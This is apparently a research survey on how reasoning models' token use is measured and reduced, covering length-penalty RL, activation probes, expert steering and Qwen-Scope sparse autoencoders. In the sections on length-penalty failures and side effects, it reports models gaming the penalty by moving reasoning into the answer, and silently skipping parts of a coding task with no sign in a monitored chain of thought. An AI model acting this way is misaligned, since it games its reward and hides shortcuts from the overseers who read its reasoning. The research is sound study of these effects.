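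The counts in the table cover all output, including answers, code and messages to software tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates tokens per task by dividing total output by the number of tasks, so taking fewer steps lowers the count. This may have happened with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Astra also takes fewer steps, averaging 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. But it scored lower than Sol on that test, so some of the work it skipped may have been useful.

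### What distorts the comparison

Tokenizers differ between developers. If one developer's tokenizer divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,250, the second developer's model appears to write 25% more. This could easily account for a small difference in token counts between two developers' models. But Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce nearly three times as many tokens as Astra's from the same text to account for the whole gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

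Effort settings can change the results more than the choice of model does. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports that with reasoning switched off, the model wrote only 12 million output tokens and scored 45, possibly on an earlier version of the index. A single token count at maximum effort is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens a customer will use at the default setting.

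Artificial Analysis tests Anthropic's Fable models with a fallback, so another Claude model answers some of the requests. The published token count includes both models' tokens.

A limit on response length can distort both the token count and the accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five closed and four open models on mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, a Kimi model and a Qwen model each averaged exactly 2,048 tokens and solved none of the problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2,020 tokens and solved 10%. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 solved 96.1% of the same competition's problems with about 25,000 tokens each. Zeng and colleagues probably cut most models off at 2,048 tokens. Their table therefore mainly shows how well each model does with little room to reason, even though it makes the open models look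 about as concise as Gemini.

*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring response length separately from accuracy on completed responses. It compares 14 models on four reasoning benchmarks and finds that their efficiency rankings are stable across every pair of benchmarks. A model that is wordy on one kind of problem thus tends to be wordy on others, which makes a combined figure like Artificial Analysis's more meaningful. All 14 models are open-weight, so the comparison doesn't show how open models rank against closed ones.

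### DeepSeek-V4-Pro at maximum effort

V4-Pro used 130 million tokens, about 30% more than the median for comparable models. Artificial Analysis normally compares an open-weight model with other open-weight models of similar size, so V4-Pro was probably wordy even for a large open-weight model.

This is compatible with DeepSeek's efficiency claims, which are about computation per token. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2, so it could write about 3.7 times as many tokens before using more computation (1/0.27 ≈ 3.7). The ratio would be different for shorter contexts.

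V4-Pro's tokens are also cheap for the customer. Artificial Analysis spent $604.51 to run the tests. The 130 million tokens cost about $515 of that, or 85%, at the $3.96 per million output tokens that i-SCOOP lists. Astra's 54.3 million tokens on the autumn version of the index cost about $2,700 at $50 per million. The tests were different and Astra is a stronger model, but a model can use more than twice as many tokens as another and still cost much less to run.

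The high token count at the maximum setting doesn't show that DeepSeek's length penalty failed, because DeepSeek designed that setting for long reasoning. Counts at the "high" setting, which DeepSeek recommends for everyday agent work, would be better evidence about the penalty.

### The 30% claim for K2.7-Code

Moonshot reported that K2.7-Code uses 30% fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, K2.6, and scores 21.8% higher on Kimi Code Bench v2. If both figures hold on the same tasks, K2.7-Code is clearly more token-efficient. But at launch Moonshot published results only on its own benchmarks, and no independent results on the standard public tests were available, so no outside test had confirmed or contradicted the saving.

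Customers could see a smaller saving even if the claim is accurate. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 reasoning tokens and 1,000 tokens of code at each step. A 30% cut in reasoning removes 300 of the 2,000 tokens, or 15% of the output. K2.7-Code also reasons before every answer, and users can't turn this off, so someone who had been using an earlier model without reasoning might use more tokens after switching.

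Moonshot has released the weights, so outsiders can test this claim more directly than OpenAI's claims about Astra. A tester could run K2.6 and K2.7-Code on the same public programming tasks, with reasoning on for both, and count the reasoning tokens each uses and the tasks each solves. Tokenizer differences should matter little because the two models come from the same family.

### Whether closed models use fewer tokens

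In 2025, open models generally used more tokens than closed ones. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* examined anecdotal reports of this difference. Open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen's used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as OpenAI's models and Grok-4, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions, according to The Decoder's *Higher token consumption can reduce the efficiency of open reasoning models*. cpldcpu, who wrote the study, said the trend was generally true but its size depended heavily on the type of problem.

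One open-weight model in that study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reasoned very briefly, especially on mathematics. This exception suggests that the difference had more to do with who trained a model than with whether its weights were public.

Measurements from autumn 2026 show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis plots each model's score against its output tokens per task and identifies the Pareto frontier, the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. This accounts for differences in accuracy, since a weak model can be on the frontier if it uses few enough tokens. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra held most of the frontier. The few other models on it, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, were at the two ends. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that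 by mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model on the frontier that wasn't from OpenAI.

No model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba was on the November frontier, which means that for each of their models in the comparison, another model did at least as well on both measures and better on one. But the same was true of every model from Google and Meta, which keep their best models closed. Fable 5.2 was on the frontier because it had the highest score, even though it used nearly four times the median number of tokens for its class.

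OpenAI's recent models reach a given score with fewer tokens than both the models whose developers have published their methods and most other closed models. The evidence does not support the broader conclusion that closed models in general are more efficient. A more exact comparison is difficult because the open and closed models' scores differ. On version 5 of the index, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 and the best closed model at the time scored 58. Artificial Analysis did not give token counts for the open models when it announced these scores.

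### What could explain OpenAI's lead

Astra used about 35% as many tokens as Fable 5.1 at the same score. An undisclosed method could explain OpenAI's lead, but so could several ordinary causes combined. For example, three separate reductions of 30% would bring token use down to about 34% of the original (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

One of those 30% reductions could come from RL with a length penalty or token budget, since Moonshot's Toggle saved 25 to 30%. Another could come from taking fewer steps in agentic tasks, as Astra does. A third could come from a network that solves more of a problem before it writes anything, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest Astra does. Better training data could contribute to all three. The real contributions may be very different from 30% each. None of these causes requires interpreting the model's activations.

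Model size is especially hard to rule out. A larger model can do more computation on each token, so it may need fewer tokens. If it does twice the computation per token and writes half as many tokens, it uses the same amount of computation in total. DeepSeek discloses that V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size, so outsiders can't adjust the token counts for size.

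The gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is also evidence, though weak, against the idea that interpretability is the main cause. Anthropic is among the most active publishers of interpretability research, yet its model used almost three times as many tokens. However, Anthropic may have chosen to let its models reason at length at maximum effort, and a company can study a model's internals without using the results to shorten its reasoning.

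## Experiments that shorten reasoning, with and without access to internals

Academic researchers have trained open models with a length penalty and published their token counts and accuracy before and after training, a comparison that most developers' reports lack. Other researchers shorten reasoning by reading or changing an open model's activations. These experiments give an idea of how many tokens each approach can save.

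### How much a length penalty saves

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, trained two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Their reward gives zero for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns:

*r* = 1 − α × σ((*L* − mean) / SD)

Here *L* is the response's length in tokens. The mean and the standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) cover only the correct responses to the same problem. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

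Suppose the correct responses average 4,000 tokens with an SD of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A correct response of 3,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.95, one of 5,000 earns 0.85, and one of 20,000 earns 0.80. A correct response of any length earns at least 1 − α, so it always earns more than a wrong one.

The table shows results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is the easiest of the three tests.

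| Training | GSM8K: tokens (accuracy) | MATH-500: tokens (accuracy) | AIME 2024: tokens (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1,626 (92.6%) | 4,044 (93.3%) | 13,173 (55.7%) |
| RL, no penalty (α = 0) | 1,346 (93.6%) | 3,340 (92.7%) | 11,725 (53.7%) |
| α = 0.1 | 813 (91.7%) | 2,824 (92.1%) | 10,893 (51.3%) |
| α = 0.2 | 249 (88.9%) | 1,978 (88.3%) | 9,209 (53.3%) |
| α = 0.4 | 106 (82.3%) | 1,719 (83.3%) | 9,832 (51.3%) |

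With α at 0.2, the model used 55% fewer tokens on average across the three tests and lost an average of 3.7 points of accuracy. Token use fell by 85% on GSM8K, 51% on MATH-500 and 30% on AIME. The formula compares each response only with others to the same problem, so it doesn't explicitly penalize length less on hard problems. The model may need more of its reasoning on those problems. The penalty also affects fewer responses on hard problems, because it applies only to correct ones and the model produces fewer of them.

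The AIME accuracies are imprecise, since the test has only 30 problems. The model even scored higher with α at 0.2 than at 0.1.

RL without any penalty also shortened the responses, by 17% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and by 11% on AIME. It therefore accounts for more than half of the 30% reduction on MATH-500 at α = 0.1. Arora and Zanette suggest that this happened because the distilled models had never been through RL, or because the training problems were too easy. A shorter chain of thought after RL therefore doesn't prove that the developer penalized length.

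The training took only about 20 hours on eight processors and used 3,200 problems. A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on its own shortest correct responses, did much worse. It cut AIME responses to 5,604 tokens, but accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.0%. Moonshot used a similar method, shortest rejection sampling, for Kimi k1.5.

### Penalties that adjust during training

A fixed length penalty can be too weak at the start of training and too strong later. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the penalty during training. It sets a target length and penalizes only the excess. The penalty coefficient λ rises when the average response is longer than the target and falls when it is shorter.

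A correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with −1. If the target is 4,000 tokens, a 12,000-token response exceeds it by 8,000, twice the target, so it loses 2λ. A correct response of that length earns 0.8 when λ is 0.1 and 0.2 when λ is 0.4. Because the reward can't go below −1, a wrong answer isn't penalized for length.

Li and colleagues tested two models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. They also tested models that other teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter original:

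| Model and training | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | 15,727 | 33.1% |
| Fixed penalty, target 4,000 | 6,635 | 31.5% |
| LEASH, target 4,000 | 5,873 | 33.9% |
| LASER-DE | 7,366 | 34.6% |
| ThinkPrune | 5,369 | 31.4% |
| L1-Max | 2,893 | 32.0% |
| **Qwen3-4B-Thinking** | 19,553 | 75.5% |
| Fixed penalty, target 12,000 | 15,953 | 73.5% |
| LEASH, target 12,000 | 14,428 | 74.6% |
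| LEASH, target 8,000 | 12,042 | 70.1% |

LEASH cut the smaller model's tokens by 63% and slightly raised its accuracy. With a looser target, the stronger Qwen model used 26% fewer tokens and lost about one point of accuracy. With a tighter target, it used 38% fewer and lost more than five points. The small distilled model may have had more unnecessary tokens to cut. The savings extended to other subjects on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where the Qwen model trained with the looser target used 20% fewer tokens and scored half a point higher.

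The small gains in accuracy may come from RL on mathematics problems rather than from shorter reasoning. These comparisons use the original models as the baseline, so they don't separate the effect of the length penalty from the effect of RL itself.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping*. Their method, LASER-D, rewards responses according to a target length, which it adjusts during training, and penalizes long reasoning more on easy problems. They tested five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and highlight a 5.3-point accuracy gain on AIME 2024 with 64% fewer tokens. When Li and colleagues tested a related version, LASER-DE, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AIME 2024 accuracy rose by 1.4 points and tokens fell by 51%.

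### How length penalties fail

A length penalty can harm a model's ability to reason if it applies to wrong answers too early in training. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the length reward from Kimi k1.5 from the start of RL on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short, and accuracy became unstable or fell.

The k1.5 formula explains much of this. Early in training, a model may get every attempt at a problem wrong, and the formula then favors the shorter attempts. The model stops exploring longer solutions it could have learned from. Moonshot reduced the problem by starting training without the length reward.

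Yuan and colleagues prevented the collapse by applying their penalty only to correct answers that are much longer than the shortest correct one, and only while accuracy is close to its best so far. The next table compares final models on the logic puzzles and on one of their three mathematics set-ups, DeepScaleR.

| Training | Logic: tokens (accuracy) | Mathematics: tokens (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
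| RL without a length penalty | 2,632 (79%) | 3,072 (47.2%) |
| Kimi k1.5 reward, added after ordinary RL | 763 (82%) | 1,678 (46.8%) |
| Arora and Zanette's reward throughout | 843 (68%) | 1,537 (35.5%) |
| Restricted penalty | 535 (93%) | 1,700 (48.0%) |

Moonshot's order of training works well here, cutting tokens on the mathematics problems by 45% and accuracy by 0.4 points, almost the same as the restricted penalty. The restricted penalty also shortens rollouts during training, so training takes less compute. Arora and Zanette's reward did badly even though it never penalizes a wrong answer for its length, so that exemption isn't always enough.

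The choice of training problems can also make response length collapse. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 processor hours to test training recipes, mostly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In their basic set-up, a response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and within 4,000 tokens, and zero otherwise. When they trained only on problems that the model solved at most half the time, response length collapsed and accuracy fell on several tests. Training on easier problems was stable, and the model did about as well on AIME 2025 as one trained on the full set.

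Wu and colleagues found that leaving wrong answers out of training also fails. The remaining answers are all correct, with short ones scoring 1 and long ones scoring 0, so the model is trained only to be brief. After about 400 training steps, it had stopped reasoning almost entirely. Wrong answers therefore need to stay in training with their ordinary low score, so that the model is also trained to be correct.

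Many RL systems subtract the group's average score from each response's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. This division can make a mild length penalty severe. Arora and Zanette consider a problem where every response is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, with α setting the penalty's strength. The best response is α/2 above the average and the standard deviation is α/√12, so its normalized score is √3, or about 1.73, whatever the value of α. Setting α to 0.05 therefore pushes toward short responses as strongly as setting it to 0.4. When they tested this step, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left it out.

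Models can also move their reasoning outside the text that the penalty counts. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) at Qualcomm trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to run on phones. When they penalized only the chain of thought, the model learned to end its reasoning section early and continue reasoning at length in the answer. This lowered the count of reasoning tokens, but the user still had to wait for the same work.

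They fixed this by counting tokens across the whole response. The prompt gives a token budget, and the reward for a correct answer starts falling below that budget and reaches zero above it. For example, with a budget of 4,000 tokens and a margin of 25%, chosen here for illustration, a correct response earns the full reward up to 3,000 tokens, half at 4,000 and none above 5,000. In a test with a limit of 6,000 tokens, responses became about 58% shorter. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95% to 92%, but that was measured with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

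This failure can go unnoticed when a developer reports savings in reasoning tokens alone. Moonshot's 30% saving for K2.7-Code is in reasoning tokens, so it wouldn't show whether reasoning had moved into the answer. The penalty in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also counts only reasoning tokens, but DeepSeek's published comparisons of effort levels count all output. Artificial Analysis also counts all output, so moving reasoning into the answer wouldn't improve a model's result there.

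### Side effects outside mathematics

A model trained to shorten its reasoning can keep its score on mathematics tests but make more mistakes on other tasks. To look for such effects, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward, then tested it on other tasks.

In one test, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, the model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at once. It returned to checking word by word when prompted to go step by step, so the training had changed its default method more than its ability to do the task.

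In another test, the model had to reorganize a program and return the complete code. A version with more training under the penalty often left out parts that it only needed to copy. Its chain of thought gave no sign that it would do this, so a monitor reading it would have missed the shortcut. When the researchers rearranged the code so that the later parts needed real changes, this version completed the whole task.

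Other effects were neutral or favorable. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one answer and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. After training with the penalty, models more often acknowledged in their chain of thought that they had relied on the hint, even when the researchers compared chains of the same length. An earlier test found the opposite, but it only searched for words from the hint and didn't check whether the model relied on it. On requests involving fraud, models refused more tersely. In 100 ordinary conversations, answer quality did not clearly change.

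These results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning is harder to monitor, because a short chain of thought can acknowledge a hint and still omit a decision to skip work. The spelling and programming tests each use very few examples, and all the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Stopping when the model has its answer

The experiments with internals mostly leave the model's training unchanged and intervene while it is in use.

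Boppana and colleagues tested their early-stopping probe on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which is far larger than the models in the length-penalty experiments. A probe that read the activations at a single token did little better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token's activations. They trained it on chains of thought cut off at random points so that it could predict the final answer from any amount of reasoning. Once the probe's confidence passes a threshold, its prediction becomes the answer.

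The probe was trained on recall questions but also worked on the harder science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. The paper's abstract reports a smaller saving of 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy.

Without access to a model's internals, an experimenter can interrupt the model and force it to answer. Boppana and colleagues compare how well this method and the probe predict the final answer, but they report token savings only for the probe.

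*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* describes a probe that doesn't need a fixed list of possible answers. Its labels come from a black-box procedure. The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and labeled the sentence according to whether the model had no confident answer, a temporary one or its final one. The probe then learned to predict these labels from activations.

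With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence that the probe labeled final saved 39% of tokens but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The probe, trained only on MATH-500, also saved 25% of tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond. It transferred poorly to a set of logic puzzles, where it saved 6% of tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

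The black-box baseline cut every chain at a fixed percentage of its length, and the probe outperformed it at every setting. This baseline is weak because it ignores what the model has written. It is also impossible to apply in normal use, because the length of the full chain isn't known in advance. The researchers say a thorough comparison with established early-stopping methods was outside the scope of their work.

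They also tested whether the text after the stopping point matters. On AIME problems, they changed 20% of the numbers in that text and let the model answer. It gave its original answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed the same share of numbers before the stopping point. When they changed half of the later numbers, it gave its original answer only 72% of the time, so the model still uses the later text to some extent, even if it could have answered without it.

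Other ways of reading internals give savings of a similar size. *NEAT* (2026) monitors the activity of individual neurons, stops the model when a signal is strong and suppresses reflection words when it is weaker. It reports 22 to 28% fewer tokens while maintaining accuracy. *Prune to Probe* (2026) briefly disrupts activations linked to continuing and stops the model if its decision is stable. Its conclusion notes that such signals can indicate when to stop without indicating whether the answer is correct. The decision can be just as stable when the answer is wrong, and stopping then prevents the model from correcting it.

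*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) offers a rare direct comparison of methods for predicting early whether a model's reasoning will ever end. It compares probes on the model's activations with a black-box predictor that uses the model's uncertainty about the next token and its repetition of text. The paper scores both by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

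After 50 tokens, the probe scored 0.615 and the black-box predictor about 0.54. The probe scored higher at eight of the nine points tested, but the difference was not statistically significant at any of them, and a test across all nine gave a *p*-value of 0.063. Activations may therefore hold some extra information, but the advantage is small and both predictors are weak.

### Steering toward shorter reasoning

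Steering requires a direction in the activations that corresponds to shorter reasoning. *Steer2Edit* (2026) computes this direction from a model's answers to the GSM8K training problems. The direction is the average difference in activations between the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of the model's chains of thought.

Because easy problems tend to have short solutions, the direction this procedure finds may partly represent how easy a problem is, as well as brevity. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes an alternative that contrasts reasoning steps that carry out a calculation with steps that reflect or change approach.

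Steering can also produce training data. *S3-CoT* (2026) steers a model along an activation direction that controls length, then uses the shorter chains of thought it samples as training examples. Using a model trained this way requires no access to its activations. If a developer did the same, the finished model would look like any other model trained on short examples.

In *TempoMoE*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) steered parts of the network instead of a single direction. They studied three models that answer questions about images. Like DeepSeek-V4, these are mixture-of-experts models, and their routers give each chosen expert a weight.

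To find experts linked to fast or slow reasoning, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the same image and question with six prompts, three asking for a direct answer and three asking for step-by-step reasoning. They recorded which experts received more weight under each kind of prompt, then switched off these candidates one at a time. They kept a "slow" expert only if the output became shorter without it, and a "fast" expert only if the output became longer.

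On separate questions, switching off two slow experts shortened the output of Kimi-VL, a Moonshot model, by 52 tokens on average, and switching off two fast experts lengthened it by 37. The experts influence length, but only slightly.

During use, the method estimates a question's difficulty from how widely the router spreads its weights. It then gives more weight to fast experts on easy questions and to slow experts on hard ones. Accuracy rose and token use fell in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest reduction in tokens was 35.4%, and the largest gain in accuracy was 2.6 points. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, a Qwen model used 13% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.9%.

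The black-box baselines in this experiment were harder to beat than a fixed cut. Skipping the reasoning altogether saved more than 60% of tokens but lowered average accuracy by 4.0 to 9.4 points. Two less drastic methods, giving each question a token budget and suppressing words of reflection, also left average accuracy below that of the unmodified model. TempoMoE therefore has an advantage over methods that need no training. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained under a length penalty, which is the alternative most relevant to developers.

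### Whether access to internals saves more

The next table puts results from both groups side by side, choosing settings that lose little accuracy.

| Experiment | Method | Model | Test | Fewer tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.1 | Length penalty | R1 distilled, 7B | MATH-500 | 30% | 93.3% → 92.1% |
| Li and colleagues, target 12,000 | Length penalty | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Four mathematics competitions | 26% | 75.5% → 74.6% |
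| *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, five sentences | Probe | gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 26% | 98% of original |
| Boppana and colleagues, 80% threshold | Probe | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% of original |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering experts | Qwen3-VL, 30B | MathVista | 13% | 81.9% → 82.9% |

No two rows from different groups use the same model and the same test, so the table can't show which approach saves more. The two MATH-500 results are almost equal, but they come from different models and different sets of problems. The probe experiment left out chains of thought for problems that the model could answer without reasoning, where the potential savings are greatest.

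The closest comparison with a black-box method involves DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues used the May 2025 version, which is also the baseline for DeepSeek's claim that V3.1 cut output tokens by 20 to 50% at the same average performance. Their probe saved a similar 30 to 50% on GPQA. But this comparison isn't clean either, because DeepSeek measured a different set of tasks and has never explained its "chain-of-thought compression training."

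A fair comparison of the length penalty and the probe would use the same model and problems for both. Researchers would train a copy of the model with the penalty, add the probe to the original, adjust both until they reached the same accuracy, and count the tokens each used. They could also add the probe to the trained copy to see whether the two methods complement each other. The probe would save little more if the penalty had already removed most of the reasoning that the model does after reaching its answer. If it still saved many tokens, interpretability would be contributing savings that the penalty alone does not achieve.

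A length penalty requires a training run, but a company that already trains its models with RL can add the penalty with a few lines of code. The trained model then needs no extra software. Training a probe takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged, but the probe has to run every time someone uses the model.

The phone system that Bondarenko and colleagues built combines a probe with a length penalty. The probe, by the usual definition, is a small classifier that uses the model's activations for the user's question to determine whether to turn on reasoning at all. It saves tokens by skipping the chain of thought on easy questions, and the length penalty shortens the chains on the remaining questions.

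### Comparing the experiments with advertised savings

Many of the token savings that developers advertise are no larger than those that researchers get from length penalties. Google claims 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Moonshot claims about 30% for K2.7-Code. Small teams saved 26 to 30% while losing about one point of accuracy, and Moonshot's Toggle saved 25 to 30% on a much larger model. Developers could therefore have achieved savings of this size without interpretability.

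Artificial Analysis measured a reduction of about two-thirds in GPT-6 Astra's token use on coding tests, which is harder to explain with a length penalty alone. LEASH came close to that reduction with a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model but saved far less with a stronger one. Other changes in Astra, such as taking fewer steps, could account for the rest.

Readers can't tell which method a developer used from the size of the saving. Probes also saved 25 to 35% of tokens on several tests, and steering experts saved up to 35%, so a claimed saving of 30% could come from a method that uses internals or one that doesn't. Most of the length-penalty experiments use models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The savings could be smaller in large models that developers have already trained to be concise. Toggle is the best evidence that a black-box reward still works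 at that scale.

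## Interpretability that developers do report using on their models

Alibaba has published three experiments in which it used interpretability to train its models to avoid endless repetition, unwanted switches between languages, and unsafe answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead describe using interpretability to audit models before release, monitor them while they are in use, and find out why they misbehave.

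### How Qwen-Scope turns activations into features

Alibaba's Qwen team describes its experiments in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), its technical report on a collection of sparse autoencoders released in April. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which people can label. In Qwen3-8B, the activations at one layer are 4,096 numbers per token. The SAE converts them into strengths for about 65,000 features, sets all but the largest 50 or 100 to zero, and tries to reconstruct the original numbers from those that remain. Because few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to something specific, such as Chinese text.

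Alibaba released 14 sets of SAEs, two for each of seven models, with a separate SAE for every layer:

| Model | Layers | Activations per token at each layer | Features per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K |
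| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K |

These models are small by current standards, with at most 35 billion parameters. According to Alibaba Cloud, the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data.

An SAE's features don't come with labels, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. One way is to compare texts that have a property of interest with texts that don't, and pick the features whose average activation differs most. Another is to collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what they have in common.

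Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, so researchers can use it to steer the model. In one case, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by their activation on that response and found a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered entirely in English.

Alibaba also uses the features to compare benchmarks without running a panel of models on them. About 63% of the features active on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, are also active on the harder MATH benchmark, but only 10% of MATH's features are active on GSM8K. A developer who already tests on MATH therefore learns little more from GSM8K. Across 17 benchmarks, a redundancy score based on features had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with one based on models' results.

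### Training a model not to repeat itself

A language model occasionally gets stuck in a loop, repeating the same words. Ordinary RL does little about this because loops are rare, and training can only discourage behavior that occurs in the model's rollouts. If 0.2% of responses loop, for example, a group of eight rollouts contains a loop only about 1.6% of the time.

The Qwen team first tried to use SAE features to steer the model toward better rollouts that it could learn from. This didn't work well because steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that need several precise steps, and it could make the text less fluent, which the model might then imitate. The team then steered the model toward bad rollouts instead, because a bad habit is easier to induce than a correct solution, and clumsy writing doesn't matter in an example that the model learns to avoid.

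The method has four steps:

1. **Find the features.** The team collected responses in which the model had looped on its own. For each repeated token, they compared the features' activations at its first and last occurrence, and kept the features that had risen most. Comparing a token with itself helps rule out differences that come from the token's meaning.
2. **Check that the features cause repetition.** Suppressing them in responses prone to looping reduced repetition, and amplifying them in normal responses induced it.
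3. **Add a bad rollout.** For each training problem, the model writes all but one of its rollouts normally. During the last one, the system adds the repetition feature at every token, which pushes the model into a loop.
4. **Train as usual.** A reward model scores the whole group, and RL makes the low-scoring rollouts less likely.

In a hypothetical example where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a loop earns 0, seven correct rollouts and one loop average 0.875. The loop is 0.875 below that average and each correct rollout is 0.125 above it, so training strongly discourages the loop.

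The team tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, starting each time from a model that had been fine-tuned but not trained with RL. The baseline was DAPO without the added rollout. DAPO is a variant of the group-comparison method that DeepSeek uses. During training, the team measured how often each model looped on roughly 10,000 separate prompts.

With the steered rollouts, repetition fell sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level in all three models. Ordinary RL reduced it only modestly. *Qwen-Scope* plots these rates as curves without listing the percentages, but it gives exact scores for six general benchmarks. Two of them, MGSM (school mathematics problems in several languages) and IFEval (instruction following), show the range of effects.

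| Model | Test | Before RL | Ordinary RL | RL with steered rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.80 | 46.48 | 52.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.12 | 70.96 | 72.40 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.56 | 77.64 | 82.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 42.29 | 40.10 | 40.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 71.04 | 70.42 | 68.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | IFEval | 71.98 | 72.29 | 71.25 |

The new method beat ordinary RL for every model on only one of the six benchmarks, MGSM. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, it scored higher in ten, lower in seven and the same in one. *Qwen-Scope* describes the effect on general ability as mixed.

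The gain on MGSM may have little to do with interpretability. When all eight ordinary rollouts are correct, their scores are equal and the group provides no training signal. Replacing one with a loop gives the other seven above-average scores, so training reinforces them. DAPO normally discards groups with equal scores and samples new ones, but the team turned that feature off to keep training steps short and predictable. Any reliably bad rollout might therefore have helped the mathematics scores.

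The experiment also lacks a comparison with a method that doesn't use interpretability, so it can't show how much the SAE features helped. A team without an SAE could copy one sentence of a normal response until it fills the length limit, then add the result to the group. If training on these artificial loops worked as well, the features would have added only convenience. Moonshot already uses a black-box method for the same fault. The training system for Kimi k1.5 detects repeated text and can penalize it, but only after a loop occurs.

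### Training a model to stay in one language

The experiment on language mixing has stronger baselines. Alibaba presented the method earlier in *SASFT* (2025), and *Qwen-Scope* repeats the main results. In all five models the team studied, the activation of the Chinese feature began to rise several tokens before the model switched unexpectedly to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

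Instead of steering the finished model, the team added a term to the training error in fine-tuning:

*L* = *L*text + λ × Σ max(0, *f* − α)

Here *L*text is the ordinary error in predicting the training text, *f* is the strength of the unwanted language's feature at a token, α is that feature's usual strength in the language of the text, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. If the Chinese feature usually has a strength of 0.5 in English text and reaches 2.0 at some token, that token adds 1.5 to the sum. A token where the feature's strength is 0.3 adds nothing.

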